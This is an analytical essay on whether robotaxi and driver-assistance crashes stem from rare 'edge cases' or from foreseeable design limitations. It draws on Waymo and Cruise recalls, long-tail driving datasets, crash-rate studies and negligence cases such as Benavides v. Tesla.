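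The car failed because it lost sight of the bus's front section after having seen it. If it had come up behind the bus and seen only the rear, the software would have had no hidden section to forecast and would probably have braked in time. This is strong evidence for the second premise, because buses brake in San Francisco all day and the software failed only when ordinary events came in a particular order.

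But the bus's rear section was visibly slowing. The software gave more weight to a forecast about something hidden than to a measurement of something visible, and a reviewer could have objected to that without thinking of buses.

The fault was also new. Cruise traced it to a software release of January 12, ten weeks before the crash, and replaced the software two days after the crash. The release added a kind of surprise that testing on earlier versions could not have found, whereas Koopman's arithmetic assumes that the kinds of surprise are fixed and that testing gradually eliminates them.

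#### The hidden police officer

On May 8, 2026, a police officer directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the intersection seemed clear, the car drove in and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* takes this account from Waymo's recall filing. It adds its own inference, which fits the events well, that the system had kept no memory of the officer's gesture.

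Waymo's software recall, number 26E087, covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo sent out the first updates in mid-September, four months after the crash, and completed them on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo and NHTSA had meanwhile been discussing how the cars should handle hand signals, so the difficulty of the repair may not fully explain the delay.

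The important detail was that the car briefly lost sight of the officer, which is hard to call rare. An officer usually stops one street to let the other move, so vehicles will often pass between the officer and the cars waiting at the line. Anyone who had listed "officer directing traffic" as a scene could easily have added "officer out of sight." The vehicle behind the obstruction was less predictable, and its presence turned a premature start into a crash. Without it, the car might have crossed an empty intersection, and perhaps nobody would have investigated.

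This crash and the one with the bus need opposite fixes. Cruise's software kept using an outdated estimate about something it could no longer see, while Waymo's seems to have discarded an instruction that was still in force. Making the software remember hidden things for longer would help in the Waymo case but do harm in the Cruise case. The software has to account for the fact that an officer's order stands until someone changes it, while a bus can slow down at any moment. People who stress configurations say the cars lack this kind of knowledge.

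#### The stop sign in a worker's hand

Koopman's example of a stop sign held by a road worker is a thought experiment, but it isolates the problem better than any of the crashes. The software could fail if it doesn't distinguish a handheld pole from one fixed in the ground. A car that treats the worker's sign as an ordinary stop sign will stop correctly and then drive into the roadworks.

Koopman considers clues that might help. The worker may be wearing a high-visibility vest, but so might a pedestrian. The roadworks may be visible or hidden around a corner. The pole may rest on the road surface instead of standing beside it. A detailed map would show the permanent signs, but some cars have no map, and a map can be wrong. Signs around schools are just as hard to interpret. A crossing guard's paddle means stop only when it is raised, and a student may be wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign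 printed on it.

By the earlier count, this failure may need only three or four features to coincide, so a team could easily test for it once someone had listed them. But "fixed in the ground" is an odd feature to list until someone has thought of the worker.

### Strange poses and long-tail datasets

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn and colleagues (2019) rendered 3D computer models of familiar objects, including school buses and fire trucks, in many positions and rotations, then ran standard image classifiers on the pictures. The classifiers recognised the objects in their usual poses but mislabelled them in 97% of all possible poses. About three-quarters of the poses that fooled one classifier also fooled an object detector trained on a different set of photographs. Someone who knows a network's internal weights can also use them to calculate a pose that it will get wrong, as the textbook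 *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes.

The 97% figure gives every rotation equal weight, including a bus standing on end, so it doesn't measure how often a car on the road would encounter a pose that the network misclassifies. The networks are also old, and they labelled single images without lidar or any record of movement. A wrong label need not cause a crash, since a car that mistakes a fire truck for a snowplough should still stop. But the experiment showed that a network can recognise an object reliably from one angle and fail to recognise it from another, which the second premise requires.

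In the 2024 journal version of *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, the engineers Henry Liu and Shuo Feng argue that extra data fixes this so slowly because safety-critical events are both rare and spread over a space with a great many variables. In their 2022 preprint, they compared the problem to detecting a rare disease.

Invented numbers can illustrate the difficulty. Suppose one scene in 100,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 99% of the dangerous scenes but wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. Among 100,000 scenes, it will usually flag the dangerous one along with about 1,000 safe ones. The same imbalance affects training. If engineers train a network on batches of 1,000 scenes, only about one batch in 100 contains a dangerous scene, and the other batches train the network only on safe ones. Liu and Feng's paper gives a statistical explanation of why rare events would be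 hard to learn, but it does not measure how much of the remaining risk comes from them.

Several teams have since built datasets of rare scenes, which give some idea of what the tail contains. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) started with 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. Rules and a language model picked out 6,888 of those miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of them, or roughly 0.03% of the total. The largest groups in the finished set of 4,021 segments are intersections, debris and pedestrians.

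Two of those groups fit the phrase "common objects in rare configurations" well. But one mile in 3,000 is not very rare. Someone who drives 10,000 miles in a year would cover about three such miles, so an experienced driver will have dealt with dozens of these scenes. The dataset also can't show how dangerous the scenes are, because the researchers chose what to look for.

Other teams define the long tail differently. *nuReasoning* (2026) counts a clip as valuable long-tail data only if the unusual element clearly changes what the car does, such as making it brake or wait. An ostrich behind a fence would not qualify. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which presents 1,000 nine-second scenarios, uses a much broader definition. It counts night driving as long-tail because 88% of its scenarios took place in daylight. A developer who reports good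 results "on the long tail" could therefore mean almost anything from near-disasters to driving at night.

*OpenLongTail* (2026) tested driving models in a simulator where the other traffic responds to the car. Two of the versions it trained on added data crashed in 5.6% of runs overall and 12.5% of runs at complex intersections, but in none of the runs with cyclists, uncommon vehicles or work zones. These results may be weak evidence that failures concentrate in particular places. The percentages would also fit a single crash in 18 scenes, eight of them at intersections, and with samples that small, finding no crashes in a category means little. Crashes are also an incomplete measure of failure in work zones. Waymo reported no collisions when its cars drove into closed freeway lanes, so a simulator that counted only collisions would not have recorded these as failures.

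If nobody can collect every configuration, a car could instead reason its way through new ones, as Ed Olson says a 16-year-old does. But *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* reports that a model can write a sensible description of the scene and the right manoeuvre, then output a path that doesn't match what it wrote. So a correct explanation from such a model is weak evidence that the car will behave correctly.

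### Two crashes with the same pickup

The second Phoenix crash is almost no evidence of how often other trucks tow pickups that way, because it involved the same truck, still driving through an area full of Waymo cars. Critics can fairly ask how a rare arrangement could lead to two crashes within minutes, but the encounters were plainly not independent. Waymo had driven a little over 10 million driverless miles when it filed the recall. Suppose such a pickup turned up at random once in that distance. A fleet of 400 cars averaging 10 mph covers about 330 miles in five minutes, so the chance of an independent second encounter in that time would be about one in 30,000.

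The objection does expose a weakness in using rarity as a defence. Both cars ran the same software, so if one misjudged an arrangement, the next was likely to misjudge it too. Human drivers would have differed in how they judged the pickup. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that a developer who plans to catch surprises through near misses and minor incidents, and fix them before they cause serious harm, must allow for "correlated activation of edge cases". In Phoenix the second crash came minutes after the first, and the company's fix did not begin until more than a week later. A quick warning to nearby cars about that truck might have prevented the second crash even before anyone understood the first.

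### Why people cope without practice

People also get through many of these scenes without having practised them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes meeting his first rolling roadblock, where a California patrol car zigzags across the freeway to hold traffic back. He didn't know what it was, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. A Waymo car in the same position tried to get past. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. He slowed because something looked wrong, then noticed the dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he couldn't see.

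If untrained people can handle unfamiliar scenes, rarity alone does not make a scene hard, but such scenes are hard for a system that depends on having seen something similar. People who blame rare configurations can accept this, and many of them say it themselves. But they can no longer use rarity as an excuse, because poor handling of unfamiliar scenes is then a general weakness of the design that developers have known about for years.

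Hogan and Koopman both slowed down before they had worked out the right answer. Slowing down suits a huge number of configurations and requires no list of them. A car can do the same only if its software detects that something is odd, and Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in such situations. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the cars in Phoenix, or the one behind the bus, treated the scene as doubtful. Human drivers handle strange roadblocks well, but they also run into stopped vehicles more than a million times a year, mostly in ordinary scenes.

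Engineers can get part of the same benefit by making fewer features matter. In his 2018 talk, Koopman described pairing a complex "doer", which drives, with a simple "checker", which forces a safe response when the car leaves a region that engineers have defined as safe. A checker that braked for any solid object getting close too fast would need little more than the object's position, distance and closing speed, which would bring the number of combinations back towards 125. It might well have stopped the Cruise car, because the rear of the bus was in view and slowing, and it might have helped in Phoenix. But it would be prone to the false alarms that troubled Tesla and Uber, and it would still depend on perception, which Koopman considered the hardest part to assure. It also would not help with the stop sign in the worker's hand, because the car has to interpret the sign before it has a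 reason to brake.

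## What robotaxi recalls and crash rates from 2025 and 2026 show

Driverless robotaxis have no one on board responsible for catching their mistakes, so their record is a better test of the two arguments than any Tesla crash. If known design limitations cause most failures, the failures should cluster in a few types of scene that a designer could have listed in advance, and they should mostly stop once the developer fixes the limitation. If rare configurations cause most failures, few should resemble one another, and each fix should barely change the total.

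The record could also be mixed, with cars failing repeatedly in one type of scene but for a different reason each time. Detecting that pattern requires knowing the causes of the incidents as well as their number, and companies have to describe what went wrong when they file a recall.

Recalls are a biased sample, though. Engineers recognise a repeated failure as a defect more easily than a one-off, so a list of recalls would overrepresent repeated failures even if one-offs did more harm. Isolated incidents can still lead to recalls. Waymo recalled its software in 2024 after two crashes with the same towed pickup, and one of its 2026 recalls followed a single car driving into floodwater.

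### Four Waymo recalls

Waymo runs the largest US fleet and supplies most of the evidence. Between December 2025 and November 2026, it filed four recalls over school buses, floodwater and closed freeway sections. It filed a fifth, over the police officer hidden by crossing traffic, on the same day as the fourth.

| Recall | Filed | What the cars did | Events Waymo listed | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
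| 25E084 | December 10, 2025 | Stopped or slowed for a school bus, then moved off too early | 12 citations | 3,067 |
| 26E026 | May 6, 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater on faster roads | 1 | 3,791 |
| 26E035 | July 2, 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones and drove at speed | 13 entries | 3,871 |
| 26E086 | November 19, 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | 11 entries | 4,488 |

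#### School buses

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars detected the school buses and slowed or stopped, but then drove on before the buses had switched off their red lights or pulled in their stop arms. The software had features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way and moved the car to clear the path.

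In this account, two sensible rules conflicted and the software followed the wrong one. The account mentions no odd angle or bad light. A reviewer could have found the conflict by asking what a car should do when it must stop for a vehicle but must not obstruct it. That favours the design-limitation view, but calling the limitation "known" would be too strong, because earlier software had the same features without behaving this way. A new release introduced the fault, as in Cruise's collision with an articulated bus.

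Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept driving. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating "increased rates" of cars passing school buses. The word "increased" suggests that some cars had also done this before the release. Waymo updated the fleet between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

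The passings continued. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passings in the 2025–26 school year in a letter posted by NHTSA, including five after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would fix the problem. In one, the car passed while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. NTSB is investigating passings in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026, about two months after the last car received its update.

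On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a remedy had worked. The agency wrote that "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

That majority is weaker evidence against the update than it seems, because the periods before and after it differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months. Suppose the cars passed 10 buses in those two months and 15 in the next six. Most of the incidents would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have halved. Outsiders can't calculate the real rates because NHTSA has not published the total, as the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) pointed out. Waymo replied in The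 Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. But schools were on summer holiday for part of that time, and a car gets a citation only if somebody records what it did.

Even on the most favorable reading, the remedy did not end the failures. It may still have fixed the conflict between the two rules, because a car can pass a school bus for other reasons, and a remote assistant's mistake has already been one of them. NHTSA intends to identify the causes of the later passings. If those causes are new, school buses will fit the mixed pattern, in which cars fail in several separate ways in one very common type of scene.

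#### Flooded lanes

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down, and kept going. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars had a defect: on faster roads, they might slow but not stop when they detected such water.

Perception worked here too, and the weakness was in how the cars responded. Waymo didn't explain why its cars would only slow, but designers have some reason to avoid a full stop, because a car that stops on a fast road for every large puddle risks being hit from behind. Tesla and Uber faced the same trade-off with false braking.

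Waymo narrowed the cars' operational design domain on the day of the incident, before it could settle that trade-off. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This is the kind of measure needed under the fourth premise of the design-limitation argument, because it reduces the danger before anyone knows how to fix the software.

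The April restrictions did not reduce the danger enough. In May, flash floods in Atlanta left one Waymo car needing recovery and held up a handful of others, Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported, and the company paused service in the city. Some of the flooded streets may have been slower roads that the restrictions didn't cover. Any one driver rarely encounters a flooded lane, but thunderstorms in the American South are seasonal, and a single storm can put water in front of many cars on the same afternoon.

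#### Freeway construction zones

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo listed 13 cases of its cars entering freeway construction zones. One car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars identified closures and responded to them. Then on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

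Waymo gave a different cause for the Bay Area entries than for those in Phoenix. It wrote that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. The first explanation resembles the school bus fault, in that one reasonable goal overrode another. Missing a closure sign, by contrast, is a failure to detect or interpret an object designed to be noticed.

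One passenger's account suggests that the cues were easy to notice. Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo in May when it drove through a construction zone in the San Francisco area. He described construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Waymo's June update was supposed to improve recognition of construction zones and prioritize them over other hazards. It also made cars slow down whenever the software detected that they might be in one. This is similar to what Hogan did at his first rolling roadblock, when he slowed down before he understood the scene. The change applies to many arrangements of cones and signs that nobody has listed. All the driverless cars had the update by June 29. Public freeway rides restarted in Phoenix on July 29, according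 to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

#### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), citing the recall filing, reports that the company released an update on November 6 meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but three more cars drove into lanes coned off for construction three days later. By the end of November, Waymo still had no permanent repair. It had taken its driverless cars off freeways, a measure Rivers compared with the company's interim response to flooding.

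California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already barred Waymo, on November 11, from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" because of "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, and cited two incidents. On November 5, three cars entered the same construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The DMV told CBS News that these incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over incidents in May. The ban will stay until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other such situations. Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states but said it would keep testing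 with specialists at the wheel.

Waymo attributed the closed-lane entries to unusual circumstances, The Straits Times reported. Each entry can be unusual in its details, since the cones, traffic and lighting are never quite the same twice. But closed-lane entries as a class are also "recurring," as the DMV put it, and people standing behind the cones have to worry about the whole class.

### How surprising are 11 entries in 40 days?

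A simple calculation can test the idea that these entries were rare accidents. Suppose that cars across the whole fleet were expected to enter a closed freeway lane once a year, and that the entries were independent of one another. October 1 to November 9 is 40 days, so the expected number of entries in that time is

λ = 40 / 365 ≈ 0.11.

When independent events occur at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing 11 or more is

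P(X ≥ 11) = Σ e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!, summed over k = 11, 12, 13, …

This comes to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹, or one in 1.6 billion billion, which is too low for the assumption of one entry a year to be reasonable.

The figure is far too extreme because the entries were not independent. As with the towed pickup in Phoenix, every car that passes a misleading arrangement of cones may make the same mistake. Suppose only one such site appears a year on average, and 11 cars enter it before the workers go home. The chance that this happens within a given 40 days is 1 − e^(−0.11), or about 10%, so the 11 entries would be mildly unlucky rather than practically impossible.

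The entries therefore need to be recounted by site. The spring list shrinks a lot, because 12 of its 13 entries fell on two days. In the autumn list, the three cars near Burlingame count as one site, assuming they are among Waymo's first eight entries. The three cars of November 9 may well have met the same closure. It is unclear where the remaining five entries took place, so the count depends on how many of them shared a site.

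| How the autumn entries are grouped | Number of sites | Chance of at least that many in 40 days, if one a year is expected |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry separately | 11 | 1 in 1.6 billion billion |
| Burlingame as one, November 9 as one, the other five separately | 7 | 1 in 29 billion |
| As above, but the other five shared one site | 3 | 1 in 5,000 |

The middle row looks the most plausible, but the sources disagree even about Burlingame. Chen (2026) wrote in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* that the three entries there happened on separate occasions, which would raise the count.

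A defender of the configuration view has a better objection to the bottom row, which is that people notice clusters after they happen. An observer might be watching 100 types of scene, each averaging one bad site a year. A year contains about nine 40-day periods, and the chance that at least one type produces three bad sites in one of them is about 17%. By that estimate, somebody somewhere should expect to see three closures in 40 days.

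But Waymo had reported freeway construction zones as a safety defect in July, three months before the autumn entries began, so nobody picked closed lanes out of 100 candidates in November. Only the choice of period needs correcting for. With that correction, the chance is about one in 550 even with three sites, and it remains negligible with seven.

The test rejects a rate of one site a year for a type of scene that Waymo had already identified and tried to make its cars handle correctly. It doesn't show whether the autumn entries had the same cause as the spring ones, or measure how many closures the cars handled properly. In May Waymo said its cars navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that pace they would have gone through 400,000 in 40 days, with one entry into a closed freeway lane for every 36,000 zones. Most of these zones were presumably on city streets. If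 one in 100 was a freeway closure, the rate would be one entry per 360 closures. Both figures still fit the claim that the cars handle a common type of scene correctly almost every time.

Together with the causes, the recalls fit the mixed pattern better than either prediction. The failures cluster in scene types that any designer could have listed, as critics of the "edge case" label expect. But the repairs did not last, which suggests the gaps were not simple to close. The configuration argument applies reasonably well within a scene type such as "closed freeway lane", where ramps, cones and other traffic can combine in many ways.

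### NHTSA's letter on emergency scenes

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to every developer of driverless systems about what he called a clear pattern of cars interfering with first responders. NHTSA (2026) described cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison rejected the "edge case" label for such scenes and called the failure a functional insufficiency. He told developers to put their resources into the problem immediately, promised to schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions, and reminded them that NHTSA could take enforcement action.

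The letter is good evidence of the regulator's view but weaker evidence of how the cars perform. Morrison named no companies and didn't say how many incidents occurred or how many emergency scenes cars had passed safely, so the failure rate is unknown, as it was with the San Francisco figures from 2023. He also didn't identify which elements fell short or what triggered the failures, and failing to detect smoke is a different problem from detecting an approaching fire engine but failing to select a place to pull over.

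The second premise of the design-limitation argument is that the developer knew of the weakness. Since July 2026, no developer who received Morrison's letter can claim not to have known about the weakness at emergency scenes. Waymo had already been working on part of the problem, and its June freeway update included a better response to emergency vehicles in construction zones. Even so, in November one of its cars tried to pass the highway patrol on Interstate 280.

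In its public replies to regulators that autumn, Waymo mostly pointed to outcomes rather than arguing about how common these scenes are. A spokesperson said the construction zone encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Wilkins reported that another spokesperson called the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" and said the data confirm that Waymo is making roads safer.

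The absence of collisions is reassuring but doesn't prove much. Even if each entry into a closed lane carried a 24% chance of a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 11 entries. The true risk is probably far lower, but 11 entries can't establish that, and entries at the same site on the same night provide even less information than 11 separate ones. Waymo's broader claim about safer roads is based on many more miles.

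### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared robotaxi and human crash rates by type of crash in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, using driverless miles up to the end of January 2025. They took the robotaxi crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA and matched the human benchmark to the same kinds of vehicles, roads and places.

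The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer of these crashes with a reported injury than human drivers did (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and 91% fewer that set off an airbag (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles and single vehicles were also significantly less frequent. The robotaxis did not do significantly worse than people in any of the 11 crash types.

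These results suggest that Waymo's cars handle ordinary encounters with crossing vehicles and pedestrians well, which is the first premise of the configuration argument. The comparison is less helpful for stopped vehicles. Rear-end crashes showed no significant reduction in injuries, but that category includes both crashes where the robotaxi hit another vehicle and crashes where another vehicle hit the robotaxi, and software cannot do much about an inattentive driver coming up behind.

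An insurance study avoids part of that difficulty, because liability claims depend on who was responsible. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), by a team from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human drivers. It found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Against recent car models only, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the human-driven cars does not explain the result.

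Waymo employees worked on both studies, and the human benchmark is open to dispute. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police, whereas robotaxi companies must report nearly all of theirs. A fair comparison therefore requires an estimate of the unreported human crashes, and an estimate that is too high makes the robotaxis look better. The human average also includes drunk, exhausted and 17-year-old drivers. Beating that average saves lives, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver would want to know how the robotaxi compares with sober drivers.

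Serious crashes are harder to compare because there are so few of them. Rivers mentions a newer claim by Waymo that its cars are in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The reliability of such a figure depends on how many crashes it is based on. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had one. That is a 95% reduction, but the confidence interval would run from about 72% to 99.9%. Deaths are rarer still. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher than the human one. The study by Kusano and colleagues covered about a fifth of that distance.

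Their data also stop ten months before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, so good results on city streets in 2024 don't resolve California's objection to what the cars did on Route 101.

Even an up-to-date crash rate would miss most of what the recalls describe. If a robotaxi passes a school bus while a child is crossing, or drives between the cones and out again, and hits nothing, the trip adds miles to the rate's denominator but no crash to the count. The benefit that Waymo's spokesperson described to Wilkins's readers concerned crashes that come from "human impairment, distraction, or error". Software can't be drunk or distracted by a phone, so a large reduction in those crashes is believable. But the recalls concern errors that sober, attentive people seldom make, such as driving off from a school bus to get out of its way, and a comparison of total crashes can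 improve year after year while those errors continue.

The trend in crashes also fits more than one account. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, in which Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. The rate would fall if a developer were steadily removing a limited set of design weaknesses. It would also fall for the first years, before progress slowed, if the tail were partly heavy, as in the earlier example.

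## Whether calling a crash an edge case shifts blame

Waymo attributed its cars' entries into closed freeway lanes to unusual circumstances, but it did not claim that nobody was at fault. Critics still worry that people who hear a crash called a rare edge case may assume that nobody could have foreseen it, and therefore that the developer did nothing wrong. They may then blame any injuries on bad luck, the driver who looked away or the pedestrian who stepped out.

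Calling a crash an edge case does not show that it was hard to foresee, because rare events can be easy to foresee. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that federal records showed only one earlier case of a Waymo touching a child. Yet the crash happened near a school with a crossing guard on duty and a 15 mph limit on the adjoining road. Cities take such measures because they expect children to run into the street.

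### Foreseeability in law

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would have expected that general kind of harm, even if nobody predicted the details. A standard illustration is the British case Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963). Post office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in, a lamp fell down the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The explosion was a surprise, but the House of Lords allowed him to recover damages because anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp.

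Florida's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in McCain v. Florida Power (1992), after a trenching machine struck an underground cable. It held that a defendant need not have foreseen exactly how an injury would happen, but added that there is no liability for freak injuries that were utterly unpredictable. A developer could try to use that exception, but it would probably have to show that the accident as a whole was freakish. That is much harder than showing that a fire truck had never before stood at that angle in that light.

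Foreseeability also matters in product liability law, which focuses more on the product than on the maker's conduct. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes the two tests Florida courts use for a defective design, neither of which requires a minimum crash rate. Under the first, a design is defective if the product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a "reasonably foreseeable manner". Under the second, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous.

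Frequency matters when a court decides how much care was reasonable. In Bolton v Stone (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and injured a woman in the road. Players had hit balls into that road only about six times in 30 years. The club could foresee that another ball would land there, but the House of Lords held that the risk was too small to require more precautions. An honest claim that a crash was rare can therefore be a partial defence. But the Lords counted every ball that reached the road, not just those that hit someone in that spot.

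The American judge Learned Hand put the comparison as a formula in 1947. A person is negligent for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is its size. Suppose one type of crash happens once per 100 million miles and does $10 million of harm on average. A test fleet that drives a million miles a year can expect $100,000 of harm a year from it, so a $1 million repair would take ten years to pay for itself. A commercial fleet that drives 100 million miles a year can expect $10 million of harm, and the same repair pays for itself in about five weeks. The crash is equally rare per mile in both fleets, but only the larger operator would find it hard to defend leaving the fault alone for a year.

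### The safety operator in Tempe

Soon after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018, the city's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the crash would have been difficult to avoid, with or without a human driving, because of how Herzberg had come out of the shadows. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and Tempe police later concluded that the crash would have been entirely avoidable if the operator had been watching the road.

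In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The NTSB had spread responsibility more widely. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Arizona's oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. The software had kept reclassifying her and then delayed braking, which left the operator as the last protection.

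*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) warned Congress about the "moral crumple zone", a phrase coined by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame for a fault in the technology. The phrase only partly fits the Tempe crash, because Uber was paying Vasquez to watch the road and she was streaming a television show. But of the parties NTSB named, only she faced criminal charges.

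The label "edge case" does little to explain that outcome. A prosecutor can show a jury that an operator was looking at her phone, but proving a crime is much harder when the failure came from many decisions by many managers.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

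Little about the crash site was unusual. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that pedestrians often used the road and that vehicles often stopped beside it. Other drivers had run the same stop sign and crashed without Autopilot. The Tesla detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not warn McGee about them or brake. According to Tesla's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on this road.

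In a motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee, the driver, was the "sole cause" of the injuries. McGee admitted that watching for stop signs was his job, and that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's 45 mph limit on that road. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car had displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake.

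The Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla's appeal, calls this "extraordinary recklessness". That implies that the driver's behavior was rare, rather than the road conditions, and Tesla's own records are evidence against that. In three months of ownership, McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

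One of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that drivers get distracted by phones all the time. Tesla could use this to argue that McGee might have crashed without Autopilot, which would make it harder for the plaintiffs to prove that Autopilot made the difference. But because such distraction is common, McGee's was also foreseeable, so it is harder for Tesla to claim surprise.

Judge Beth Bloom left that question to the jury. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that she held McGee's carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let those about design and warnings proceed. According to *Benavides v. Tesla*, by the defence law firm WSHB, she concluded that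 a reasonable jury could find that feasible alternatives, such as stricter limits on where Autopilot would operate, might have reduced foreseeable misuse.

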